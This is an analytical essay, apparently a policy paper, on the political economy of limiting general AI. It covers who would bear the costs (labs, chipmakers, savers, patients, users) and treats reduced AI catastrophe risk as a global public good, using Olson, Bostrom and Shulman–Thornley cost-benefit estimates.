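Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was much less sympathetic to a slowdown. In September 2026 he wanted companies to develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026). He also suggested that the alarm about AI's threat to computer security also served as a sales pitch (Hsiao, *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*, 2026).

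Huang and Amodei spoke one after the other at a conference that month. Amodei argued for a slower pace, but said that people were using only 5 to 10 per cent of AI's potential value and that the market could keep growing. Huang answered that safety was an engineering problem and that no new laws were needed, according to Jeong Seung-pil (2026), in iNews24's *"Pacing AI" versus "solving it with technology"*. Their commercial positions could explain much of this disagreement. If every lab slowed down, Anthropic could keep finding customers for its existing models. Nvidia would still sell chips for running those models, but it would lose sales whenever a lab delayed training a larger one. Huang has since stepped down, but Nvidia still has reasons to want more training.

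The companies divide differently over open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. On 24 July, four days before the employees' letter, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending these models. Willison counted 235 companies among the signers, including Nvidia and Amazon. Google and OpenAI joined later, though they mostly sell closed models. Anthropic did not sign, but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

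Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money can help predict its position. Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips, and it has since agreed to buy Hugging Face. Closed labs may have to cut their prices when customers can run a similar model themselves. Google and OpenAI signed late, which shows that this explanation doesn't fit every company.

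Open-weight developers would have especially good reason to fear a limit on general AI. Amodei has argued that nobody can revoke or update a model's weights once its developer has released them. A regulator could license a closed lab to keep selling a general model and withdraw the licence if the model proved dangerous, but it could not recall weights that people had already copied. A closed lab might therefore support a limit that hurt its own business if the limit hurt open-weight rivals more. Colgan, Green and Hale call this strategic repositioning, and it may partly explain why some lab leaders have proposed regulation.

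These divisions would matter most in a fight over a moderate rule. A licensing scheme might set Anthropic against Nvidia and leave cloud companies undecided. A strict narrow-only rule would threaten the labs' survival and their suppliers' sales, so it would probably unite most of the industry against it, except perhaps some makers of narrow tools.

### How concentrated the losses are

Anthropic sold only about 5 per cent of its shares in November, so founders, staff and earlier investors would still bear most of any fall in its value. In the invented example, a party needed a stake of $1 billion to justify paying for a $10 million campaign alone. About 0.07 per cent of Anthropic is worth that much. Several founders and investment funds probably own more, and Google, Amazon and Nvidia have far larger sums at risk. The opponents of a strict limit are therefore what Olson calls a privileged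 group, meaning that at least one member has enough at stake to justify paying for the campaign alone.

Millions of other people would lose money too, because pension funds commonly hold shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and the other large companies that have invested in AI. If such shares made up 30 per cent of a $100,000 pension and a limit cut their value by a third, the saver would lose $10,000. She would be no more likely to organise a lobby than the citizen who stood to gain $4,000 from the invented law. But she might vote against a politician she blamed for the loss, and a government might drop the limit because it feared a fall in the stock market, even if no saver complained.

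Local governments are fewer and already organised. A county that relies on property tax from a data centre has officials whose job is to defend its budget, and it can work with other counties in the same position. Colgan, Green and Hale describe the Polish town of Bełchatów, where a coal and power company employs 8,000 people and most of the other residents depend on it indirectly. Data centres employ far fewer people once they are running, so residents are unlikely to be as loyal to them. But the sites reported for Anthropic's leased chips are in both Democratic and Republican states (New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana), which gives legislators from both parties a local reason to oppose a strict rule.

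The largest losses would therefore be concentrated, although many others would lose too. An investor with a billion dollars at stake has just as much reason to lobby when millions of savers also lose a little. These smaller losses probably make a strict limit harder to pass, since the companies could truthfully tell legislators that their constituents' pensions and local budgets were also at risk.

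## What patients and ordinary users would lose

Savers and counties stand to lose money from a limit on general AI. Patients could lose years of life if the limit delayed a treatment they needed. Patients therefore have a strong reason to oppose a limit, and they have won several past disputes over medicine. But they have mostly fought over specific drugs, and nobody can yet name one that a limit on general AI would prevent.

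### Known patients and unknown ones

A man with Huntington's disease knows he has it. Campaigners can find him through his clinic or a support group, where he may already have met others with the illness. Many more people will fall ill twenty years from now, but they can't form a group today because they don't know they will be patients.

Even the man with Huntington's would struggle to tell what he had lost because of a limit on AI. When a regulator rejects a drug, a patient can point to the drug and to the official who rejected it. But if a limit stopped a lab from training a model that would have helped a biologist find a treatment in 2034, he would still have no treatment, and he would have no way of knowing that one would have been found.

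To see how much this matters, suppose 30,000 people have a fatal disease and each values a cure at $1 million, for a total of $30 billion. If a cure exists and a $10 million campaign raises its chance of approval by one percentage point, the expected gain is $300 million. Now suppose no cure exists, and a limit on general AI would lower the chance of finding one by one percentage point. The limit would then cost the patients an expected $300 million. Spending $10 million to make the limit one percentage point less likely would bring them an expected gain of only $3 million, so the campaign would be a waste of money even if they organised perfectly.

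But a limit would affect many diseases at once, so a hundred such groups would together gain $300 million from the same $10 million campaign. Each group could still leave the others to pay for it, which is Olson's free-rider problem.

### What patient campaigns have won

AIDS activists are the best-known example of patients changing how a government regulates medicine. They built on existing groups. In *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, Padamsee (2018) describes how gay community groups that had taught men about hepatitis B quickly turned to supporting the sick and preventing infection.

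On 11 October 1988, the protest group ACT UP brought about 1,500 activists to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines, to demand faster research and approval, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. Within days the agency announced a quicker approval procedure. Earlier pressure probably mattered more than this one protest, because the agency could hardly have devised the procedure that fast and had already widened access to experimental drugs in 1987. According to Padamsee, ACT UP's confrontations with officials sped up drug approval by two years or more.

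The activists wanted careful testing as well as fewer rules. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs* reported that the head of the National Gay and Lesbian Task Force worried the FDA might stop testing drugs after approving them early. In The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, a veteran of the campaign recalled that members also fought for rigorous evidence, because a drug that didn't work would not save them. Patients who hope for a great deal from AI might likewise want regulators to watch it closely.

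AIDS activists mostly wanted access to drugs that companies were already developing. The campaign for the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewards companies for developing drugs for rare diseases, is a closer parallel to the AI case because some of the patients had no drug to fight for. *Orphans in the Market* (Mikami, 2017) traces the campaign back to people who did have one. One of them, Sharon Dobkin, had myoclonus, a rare neurological symptom. A substance helped her, but no company would manufacture it. She told Congress that the worst thing was to "hold a treatment in his hand", see it work and then lose it.

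Abbey Meyers of the Tourette Syndrome Association asked other patient groups whether they had the same problem. Some represented people whose diseases had no effective treatment and who feared that no company would ever look for one. Representative Henry Waxman took up their cause, and his bill offered companies incentives to develop new drugs as well as to bring existing ones to market.

People can therefore campaign for a cure that doesn't exist. But these patients knew which disease they had, and they could see that companies neglected it because too few people had it to make a drug profitable. The law addressed that problem directly by giving tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales to companies that developed such drugs. To campaign against a limit on general AI, patients would have to believe that a future model would speed up research on their own disease, and that the resulting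 drug would reach them in time.

Makers of generic drugs also backed the cause, seeing a chance for good publicity, and the main drug-industry association then dropped its opposition to a separate law. *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions* (Fermaglich and Miller, 2023) reports that by 2022 the Act's programme had led to approved drugs for 392 rare diseases. Some of those drugs would probably have appeared anyway. For example, two companies claimed the incentives for a growth hormone that they had been developing since the late 1970s.

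### Who pays for patient groups

*Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) cites estimates that 68 per cent of patient advocacy organisations, and 83 per cent of the largest, receive donations from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Only about one in eight gets more than half its income that way.

Kanter and Mankowitz also examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022 at which the FDA's outside advisers voted on drug questions. At 38 per cent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an organisation that took drug-company money. At 11 per cent, the organisation took money from the maker of the drug under review.

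*Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* (Hennessy, Fahey and Larkin, 2024) cites four studies of controversial issues in which industry-funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests. The money may have swayed the groups, or companies may have picked groups that already agreed with them.

In 2020, 74 drug companies paid £22.6 million to 341 patient organisations in the UK. Gentilini and Parvanova (2023), in *Industry funding of patient organisations in the UK*, found that 90 per cent of the money went to groups whose disease area matched a drug that the payer sold or was developing. Drug companies have little reason to fund a campaign for people waiting for a drug that nobody has thought of yet.

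An AI company might have a reason to work with a patient group, because it would be defending its general model rather than a particular drug. Legislators would probably be more sympathetic to the group than to the company. But the group would risk its reputation for independence, which is much of what makes its support valuable.

### Appeals to future cures

No patient group appears to have taken a public position on whether governments should limit general AI. The National Health Council is an American umbrella body whose 180-odd members include the leading patient organisations and some drug companies. Its *Statement for the Record* (2025), submitted to Congress in September of that year, asked for careful oversight of medical AI, less biased data, prompt insurance coverage of new technology and a role for patients in making policy. It did not mention limits on general AI. But the Council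 wrote it a year before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, so the omission is weak evidence of how the Council would react if a limit came close to passing.

Other people already speak for patients. When the sponsors announced the bill, the technology think tank ITIF (2026) responded that more capable AI "could accelerate medical breakthroughs" and that a ban would "sacrifice much of that promise". It named no patient group and no treatment that the ban would delay. Casar has also invoked medical breakthroughs, but he says his bill would still allow them.

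Another pro-AI group, AFTF, cited patients when it asked Congress to override state AI laws. AFTF's *AI and the Future of American Health Care* gives examples such as software that spots polyps during a colonoscopy and software that predicts who will survive a rare cancer. Both jobs suit narrow tools, which a narrow-only policy would permit. An opposing essay in *The Nation* (2026) urged patients and health workers to keep their power over how AI enters health care.

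An appeal to future cures can work without any patient group behind it, because most legislators and voters know someone who has had cancer. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026) disputes the argument that if superintelligence will cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is in effect letting people die. Supporters of a limit make a similar appeal on behalf of future people whom an AI catastrophe would kill.

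### How a medical carve-out would divide patients from AI firms

Legislators could respond to this appeal by exempting medical AI. Patients would keep tools that read scans or predict protein structures, while general AI firms would still lose their main product. The firms would then find it harder to claim that they share patients' interests.

In the hearings on the Orphan Drug Act, drug companies described the lack of drugs for rare diseases as an extreme case of a wider problem, slow FDA approval, and asked for faster approval of all drugs. Waxman treated the lack of these drugs as a separate problem caused by small markets. Mikami argues that once the industry accepted his bill, it could no longer cite patients with rare diseases to argue for looser rules on other drugs.

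A carve-out would satisfy patients only if the permitted tools could deliver most of what they hoped for. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, thinks they could. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), she argues that poor data, the complexity of biology, badly designed incentives and the time it takes to see how a disease progresses in human bodies hold up new cancer treatments, rather than a shortage of intelligence. She points out that AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on one well-defined problem. The cancer scientist Trey Ideker told Fortune (2025) that AI could make "a massive dent" in cancer within eight years but would not solve it alone, and he too considers data the main obstacle.

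Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. If he is right and this requires general systems, limiting them could deprive patients of decades of medical progress, and exempting narrow tools would do little to make up for it.

Javorsky's main evidence against this view is that medical knowledge has grown enormously while the number of new drugs approved each year has hardly risen. That is suggestive, but having more published findings is not the same as having a more capable researcher. A general system that could design and run experiments might produce much of the missing data. It would still have to wait for patients in a trial to get better or worse, so Amodei's shortest timescale looks hard to achieve for diseases that progress slowly.

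Javorsky also wants AI to cut medical bureaucracy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*. Much of that work is reading and writing documents, which general language models do well. So even on her account, patients would probably lose something under a strict narrow-only rule. They would lose less under Aguirre's scheme, because it would leave today's general models in use.

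A carve-out also needs a boundary, and companies have a motive to evade it. In 1984, Congress defined a rare disease as one with fewer than 200,000 American patients. An FDA official had proposed 100,000, but Meyers warned her that this would leave out Tourette syndrome, multiple sclerosis and narcolepsy. A rival later accused the biotechnology company Amgen of "salami slicing" by obtaining the Act's benefits for one rare use of a drug with several other uses. An AI lab could similarly train a general model "for medicine" and then sell it for everything else. A stricter definition would prevent this, but might exclude tools that patients want.

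### What a billion users would defend

More than a billion people use AI, most of them through general models. Much of the loss from a strict limit would therefore be as diffuse as its benefit. If a billion people each lost a service worth $100 a year to them, their combined loss would be $100 billion a year, well above Anthropic's annual revenue.

Claim 1, that the costs fall on few parties, is therefore not true of all the costs, but the labs still have as much reason to fight restrictions. A lab that fights to keep its chatbot legal also protects the chatbot's users, who can free-ride on its lobbying.

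Users can help the lab in return. AI companies employ relatively few people, but they can reach their users every day through the product. If a message includes a button that contacts a legislator, users need only a few seconds to respond. Esteban and Ray's model suggests that large groups do best when each member has to do very little.

In 2015, when New York Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to cap the growth of ride-hailing, Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed customers the long waits the company said a cap would cause, and invited them to complain. The city shelved the plan within days. But the city council passed a cap in 2018, after taxi drivers' debts and crowded streets had changed the debate.

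TikTok's campaign went worse at first. In March 2024, the app urged its American users to call Congress about a bill that would force its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell it or face a ban. Users flooded congressional offices with calls, and the committee considering the bill approved it 50 to 0 the same day. Some members took the calls as proof of the influence they feared. The bill became law that April. But at the January 2025 deadline, the app was offline for less than a day. President Trump, who credited it with helping him win young voters, repeatedly postponed enforcement until a deal kept it running. Users' attachment to the app probably made politicians reluctant to enforce the law.

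In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argue that platform companies draw power from consumers who rely on them, even when those consumers are not organised. Politicians hesitate to take away something that people use every day. This power weakens when people start to think about the company as citizens rather than consumers, for instance after a privacy scandal. A serious AI accident could have the same effect on chatbot users.

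Users mainly defend what they already have, as Dobkin did with her treatment. A strict narrow-only rule would take away chatbots that people already use at work, while a cap on larger models would let them keep those and deny them only better ones they had never tried. A limit that spared existing models would therefore provoke much less opposition from users, but it would also leave in place whatever danger those models pose. This compromise becomes less attractive to supporters of a limit the longer they wait, because the models people already rely on become more capable each year.

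Polls that seem to show users supporting a limit need careful reading for the same reason. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reported that 64 per cent of Americans in its own poll wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Many of them presumably use chatbots, but the question was about a technology they did not have, so it gives little idea of how they would react to losing one they already use.

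Some users have much more than $100 a year at stake. Since 2023, for example, the app Be My Eyes has used OpenAI's general models to describe photographs to blind people. A strict rule would take that help away at once. Blind people already have national organisations that lobby for them, and these might well oppose it sooner than any group waiting for a cure.

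## Lower catastrophe risk as a benefit shared by everyone

Labs, savers, patients and chatbot users would each lose something from a limit on general AI. If the limit worked, they would all have a lower chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, as would people who had never heard of the limit. Claim 2 is that this benefit spreads over everyone alive and everyone not yet born. That is mostly right about who would gain, but it is much less certain that each person would therefore gain only a little.

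### A global public good

A public good is global if people in every country benefit from it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as examples, and considers whether AI safety is one too. A company that makes its models safer pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to other people, so companies may do too little safety work.

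A lower risk of human extinction is an unusually pure public good, because nobody can buy it for themselves alone. A rich family can protect itself from floods by moving uphill, and perhaps from a pandemic by retreating to a well-stocked house. It may then see less reason to pay for protecting everyone else. But it couldn't escape something that killed everyone, so the rich and powerful need this risk lowered as much as anybody.

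Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) explains why countries are likely to do too little about existential risks, which it defines as those that threaten to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. A large country that reduces such a risk pays for the work but receives only a small part of the benefit. Even a world government would have this problem, because most of the people who would benefit have not been born. Bostrom therefore calls the reduction of existential risk a "pan-generational" public good.

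### How contributions combine

Blomquist and colleagues describe three ways in which countries' efforts can combine to produce a global public good.

| How efforts combine | What everyone gets | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | The total of all efforts | Countries jointly develop standards for assessing safety |
| Weakest link | The level of the lowest effort | Every country monitors the AI that companies build and use there |
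| Best single effort | The level of the highest effort | One team finds a way to prove that a system is safe |

Suppose three countries make efforts of 9, 9 and 1. Everyone gets a benefit of 19 if the efforts add up, 1 if only the weakest effort counts, and 9 if only the best effort counts. If the third country raises its effort from 1 to 4, the benefit rises to 22 in the additive case and to 4 in the weakest-effort case, but stays at 9 in the best-effort case.

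A ban on highly capable general AI is closest to the weakest-link case. A system that escaped human control could threaten everyone, wherever its developer was based, so a ban that every country but one obeyed might protect nobody. Bostrom argues more generally that every state may have to join in giving up dangerous research, "since a single defector could annul any benefits of collaboration".

The comparison is not exact. Only countries able to build such a system matter, and the concentration of chip manufacturing keeps their number small, although better algorithms will tend to increase it. A defector also needs time to catch up. If developers outside a ban were two years behind those inside it, the ban could delay the dangerous system by up to two years, giving people time to prepare. A limit in one country can therefore help even if others refuse to join.

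Free-riding is less attractive in a weakest-link case than when efforts add up. A country that keeps burning coal still benefits from other countries' emissions cuts, but a country that builds the forbidden AI system endangers itself along with everyone else. A government that took the danger seriously would have good reason to obey a ban if it trusted the others to do the same. The ban is more likely to fail because some government thinks the danger is small, wants the economic growth, or suspects its rivals of cheating.

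The contributions of citizens who campaign for a limit in their own country do add up, but each citizen can leave the work to the rest, as Olson predicted. The benefit of winning may also depend on what other countries do. If a national limit helped only when other countries followed, and the chance of that was one in four, the expected benefit of winning at home would fall by three quarters.

Research on making general AI safe can come closer to the best-single-effort case, because one rich lab or philanthropist could pay for a discovery that everyone then used, without having to persuade a legislature. Opponents of a limit can therefore offer safety research as an alternative. However, Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety research often makes AI more capable too, so sharing the results widely could spread some of the danger.

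### Three meanings of "diffuse"

People call a benefit diffuse when many people share it, when each of them gains very little, or when the gain is hard to see. These often go together. Abolishing a sugar tariff, for example, might save each household a few dollars a year, which hardly any would notice. A lower risk of catastrophe also benefits many people and is almost impossible to see, but each person's own life is at stake.

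Economists' standard way to price small changes in the risk of death is the "value of a statistical life." If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This measures what people will pay for slightly more safety, not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

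At that price, cutting the chance that everyone dies by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10,000 to the average American, or $3.3 trillion across 330 million Americans. The saver whose AI-related pension shares fell in value by a third also lost $10,000.

The benefit to each person need not be small, but this doesn't solve the problem of organising. A stake of $10,000 is still far below the $1 billion the citizen in the invented example would need to break even on her $50. A large personal stake is more likely to affect how she votes, because voting takes little effort and she may care a great deal about which candidate would keep her alive.

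Each American has a large stake in preventing an AI catastrophe only if the danger is large. If AI had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, removing that danger completely would be worth $10 to each American and $3.3 billion to all Americans, about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter. The benefit would then be small for each person as well as widely shared. People who disagree about how dangerous general AI is will therefore disagree about whether a limit would do much for each person.

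The owners of AI labs would share in the benefit, but few would support a limit out of self-interest. A founder who valued her own life at $1 billion would gain $1 million from a limit that cut her risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point. She would be worse off overall if the limit cost her more than that, and many founders would lose far more. She might still support it if she thought it would reduce the risk by much more, or if she also cared about other people's lives.

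### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies

Governments already use the value of a statistical life to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same method to catastrophes from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They conclude that the American government should spend far more on preventing them, even if it considers only people alive today.

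A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the chance of disaster over the next century at 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war. If these risks are independent, they combine to about 17 per cent. Spread evenly over the century, that gives the average American roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The near-term risk would be higher if most of the danger from AI came in the next few years.

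Shulman and Thornley then consider a ten-year package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would kill at least five in nine, since the world has fewer than 9 billion. Each American's risk of death would therefore fall by about 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. These lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest value of a life that the US Department of Transportation uses.

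Because the benefit comes later than the spending, the estimate discounts it by 7 per cent a year for ten years, which reduces it to $646 billion. There is also a less cautious version of the estimate.

| | Cautious inputs | Less cautious inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of a global catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of one American life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
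| Value to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Cost | $400 billion | $400 billion |
| Benefit for each dollar spent | $1.62 | About $20 |

About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Even on the cautious inputs, their share is worth $517 billion, which is more than the package would cost. A government that gave no weight to people born later would therefore still have reason to pay for it.

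The result depends heavily on the 0.1-point cut, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that all fit what we know about ours. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If the true figure were one in two thousand, the cautious estimate of the benefit would fall to $323 billion and the package would fail the test. Even if the whole package passed, some parts could fail on their own, because a few very effective measures can make up for several poor ones.

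The package is also very different from a narrow-only policy. Most of the money would go to pandemic measures such as protective equipment, vaccines and a network that checks waste water for new germs. AI safety and governance might get up to $10 billion. A limit on general AI would cost the government much less than $400 billion to run, but it could cost companies and users much more than that in lost profits and products. If Americans lost $6.6 trillion, the limit would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by 0.2 percentage points to break even, valuing each life at $10 million.

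Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of better products and cures. They list this loss among the burdens of a policy that would accept extreme sacrifices today for tiny cuts in existential risk, and they doubt that a democratic government could adopt and keep such a policy. Their argument therefore supports spending money on prevention more directly than it supports banning general AI, though it would also support a ban that reduced the risk enough.

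Few people may campaign for a policy even if it passes a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley accept Olson's reasoning and write that although a safer world is in many people's self-interest, "working for a safer world ...". They hope that longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, will do this work for other reasons. Longtermists are much like the committed believers whose behavior Olson thought his theory explained badly.

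### Why the case is weaker in smaller and poorer countries

One published objection is that the argument is much weaker outside the United States. Britain has about 68 million people, and its government values a life at roughly £2 million, so a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the chance of everyone dying is worth £136 billion to Britons. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about an eighteenth of its value to Americans. The lower value of a life reflects what people can afford and which method their government uses, and doesn't mean that British lives matter less.

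With Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, their package would be worth only about £38 billion to Britain, roughly an eighth of its cost. A British government that considered only its own citizens would refuse to pay for it alone, but would happily let the United States do so. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. Shulman and Thornley respond that countries could share the cost. On their cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive even for the United States alone, but a group of countries could gain by paying for it together.

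This objection is weaker against a limit on general AI. The package costs $400 billion whoever pays, so a small country gets a small benefit for a large fixed cost. A limit would cost a small country less than a large one, because the small country has fewer users and probably no frontier lab. Its benefits and costs would both be smaller, so the balance between them might not change much.

The weakest-link problem also limits what one country can achieve alone. The United States has so much at stake in pandemics that it might pay for a monitoring network by itself, which would make the world's countries what Olson called a privileged group. But it cannot obey an AI ban on another country's behalf. However much Americans would gain from a worldwide limit, they would still need the agreement of any government that could build the forbidden systems and thought its own people would lose by giving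 them up.

### What future generations add

Bostrom estimates that Earth could support at least 10^16 more human lives, assuming it stays habitable for a billion years with a billion people living on it at any time. Cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save an expected 8 million of the 8 billion people alive today and add an expected 10 trillion future lives. If each of those future lives matters as much as one today, almost any reduction in the risk is worth almost any sacrifice by people alive today.

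Many people reject this reasoning. Some think it is terrible to kill someone but no loss if a possible person is never born. The numbers also depend on humanity lasting for a very long time once it survived the present danger. If every century had a one-in-six chance of extinction, humanity would survive only five more centuries on average. With ten billion births a century, that would mean about 50 billion future people, which is six times as many as are alive now but far fewer than 10^16.

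Future people have no say in today's politics, however many of them there may be. Bostrom points out that they would pay the present generation enormous sums for slightly more safety if there were a way to make the trade. A government can charge them a little by borrowing money for prevention and leaving them to repay it, but living politicians must agree to the loan.

Shulman and Thornley think more living people could come to care about future generations. They cite a survey in which 23 per cent of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped humanity out. The share rose to 50 per cent when respondents were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing that extinction would be uniquely bad,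 and the survey doesn't show how much they would give up to prevent it.

Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on it. That would pay for substantial refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start again, but it is tiny compared with what AI companies would lose from a strict limit. Including the unborn in claim 2 adds only slightly to the beneficiaries' political strength, even though it vastly increases their number.

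### Why prevention earns politicians little credit

People living under a limit on general AI would know which products they had gone without, but they couldn't point to a catastrophe that the limit had prevented. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe over ten years is 2 per cent without a limit, and people think it equally likely that a limit would halve that chance or do nothing. After ten years under the limit without a catastrophe, they should be only 50.25 per cent confident that it works, because that outcome was very likely either way. Even if a working limit would cut the risk from 30 per cent to 10, ten years without a catastrophe would raise their confidence only to about 56 per cent.

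Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters reward this kind of invisible success. They compared federal spending on natural disasters with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, gained the president's party about one additional vote for every $27,000 spent. They detected no gain in votes from spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and hurricane planning.

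The government's spending matched these incentives. From 1985 to 2004, it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage in the next four years and about $15 in total. An additional project might save less than the average one, but the average return was so high that the government was probably spending too little.

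Voters didn't reward preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within a single term, so the type of benefit seems to matter more than whether it arrives before the president leaves office. Voters responded only to relief that went directly to individuals, and gave no detectable credit for shared relief such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for supporters of a limit on general AI, because the limit would give people a shared protection and take away products that they use as individuals.

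Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. When they surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention raised a governor's support about three times as much as spending on relief did.

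Gilens and colleagues also found 11 statewide referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put on general-election ballots since 1990. Voters approved nine of them (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of legislature-referred referendums on all subjects over a similar period. This shows that prevention measures can pass, but 11 referendums are too few to show that such measures are more popular than others.

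The two studies are compatible. The researchers told respondents what each governor had done, but in a real election, most voters have seen relief workers on television and have never heard of the flood-control project that kept another town dry. Voters may well want prevention but fail to reward it because they don't know who provided it. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that state legislators also underestimate how much their constituents care about prevention, which would give them even less reason to publicize their own prevention work.

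If missing information is the main problem, a limit on general AI has an advantage over flood control. A ban on superintelligence would be front-page news, and a politician could claim credit the day it passed, without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happened. Keeping the ban in place would be harder, because its supporters would have to defend it year after year without a disaster as evidence of the danger, unless a smaller AI accident reminded people why they had wanted the ban.

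### The sceptics' case

A limit provides a public good only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe. The benefit is the difference between the risk without a limit and the risk with one, and a sceptic can doubt either number.

Nobody can measure the risk from past frequencies, because no AI catastrophe on this scale has happened. Bostrom concedes that estimates of total existential risk depend heavily on subjective judgement. Shulman and Thornley call their AI figures more speculative than those for pandemics or nuclear war. They cite a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. But they also note that in an earlier survey, small changes in question wording had changed researchers' answers by an implausible amount. Someone who distrusts such estimates may reasonably think the real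 risk is far lower, but it could also be far higher, so distrust alone is not a reason to ignore the danger.

Even if the risk is large, a limit might not reduce it. Developers could move to a country with looser rules, or train a dangerous system with less computing power than the law covers. Someone could use a narrow biology tool that remained legal to help design a pathogen. In each case, companies and users would bear the costs of the limit without anyone being safer.

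A limit could also raise the risk of catastrophe. It might hold back careful developers and let reckless ones take the lead, or delay general systems that would have helped stop a pandemic. Bostrom, who thinks reducing existential risk should be a global priority, warns that governments could use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies and restrictions on civil liberties. He thinks badly designed precautions could easily increase the total risk.

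If the sceptics are right, Olson's theory would not be needed to explain why a limit failed, because legislators would have rejected a policy that was not worth adopting. This makes claim 2 hard to test by watching what legislatures do. A bill might fail because organised companies beat a public with more at stake, or because most of the public did not believe it had much at stake.

Supporters of a limit don't need to convince everyone, but people who doubt the danger have no reason to join them, even if the limit would save their lives. The group with a motive to act is therefore much smaller than the group that would benefit. But if only one American adult in ten thought the danger was serious, that would still be about 25 million people, enough to be what Olson calls a latent group.

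## Governments that want growth

Governments exist partly to solve the problem that Olson described. A government can tax people who would never have contributed voluntarily, so it can pay for a public good without waiting for 25 million worried citizens to organize. Leaders who thought general AI was dangerous could limit it even if nobody had campaigned for a limit. But leaders also want economic growth, tax revenue, military strength and influence abroad, and a limit could reduce each of these. Governments also face Olson's problem among themselves, because no world government can tax them.

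### What a limit would cost a state

Suppose general AI would add half a percentage point a year to growth in the United States, whose economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year. After ten years without it, output would be about 5 per cent lower than it would have been, a loss of $1.5 trillion a year at the economy's present size. Federal taxes take about 17 per cent of output, so the government would collect about $260 billion a year less. The half point is an assumption, and economists disagree widely about the true figure. If narrow tools could supply half of the extra growth, a policy of allowing only narrow tools would cost half as much.

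Military strength, unlike growth, is relative. If the United States and China both gave up general AI, both would lose growth but neither would fall behind the other. If only one gave it up, that country would lose growth and fall behind, and it might also have to defend itself against attackers who still had general models. Hackers attacked Britain's work and pensions ministry in late November 2026, and the British government thinks AI tools made the attack possible, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A state could exempt its armed forces from a limit, but its rivals would have little reason to believe that it had stopped.

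These costs depend heavily on a country's place in the AI industry.

| Cost of a strict limit | States with frontier labs (United States, China) | States with data centres or AI investments (Ireland, Norway) | States that mainly buy AI (most others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Lose a leading industry and better tools | Lose construction, investment returns and better tools | Lose better tools |
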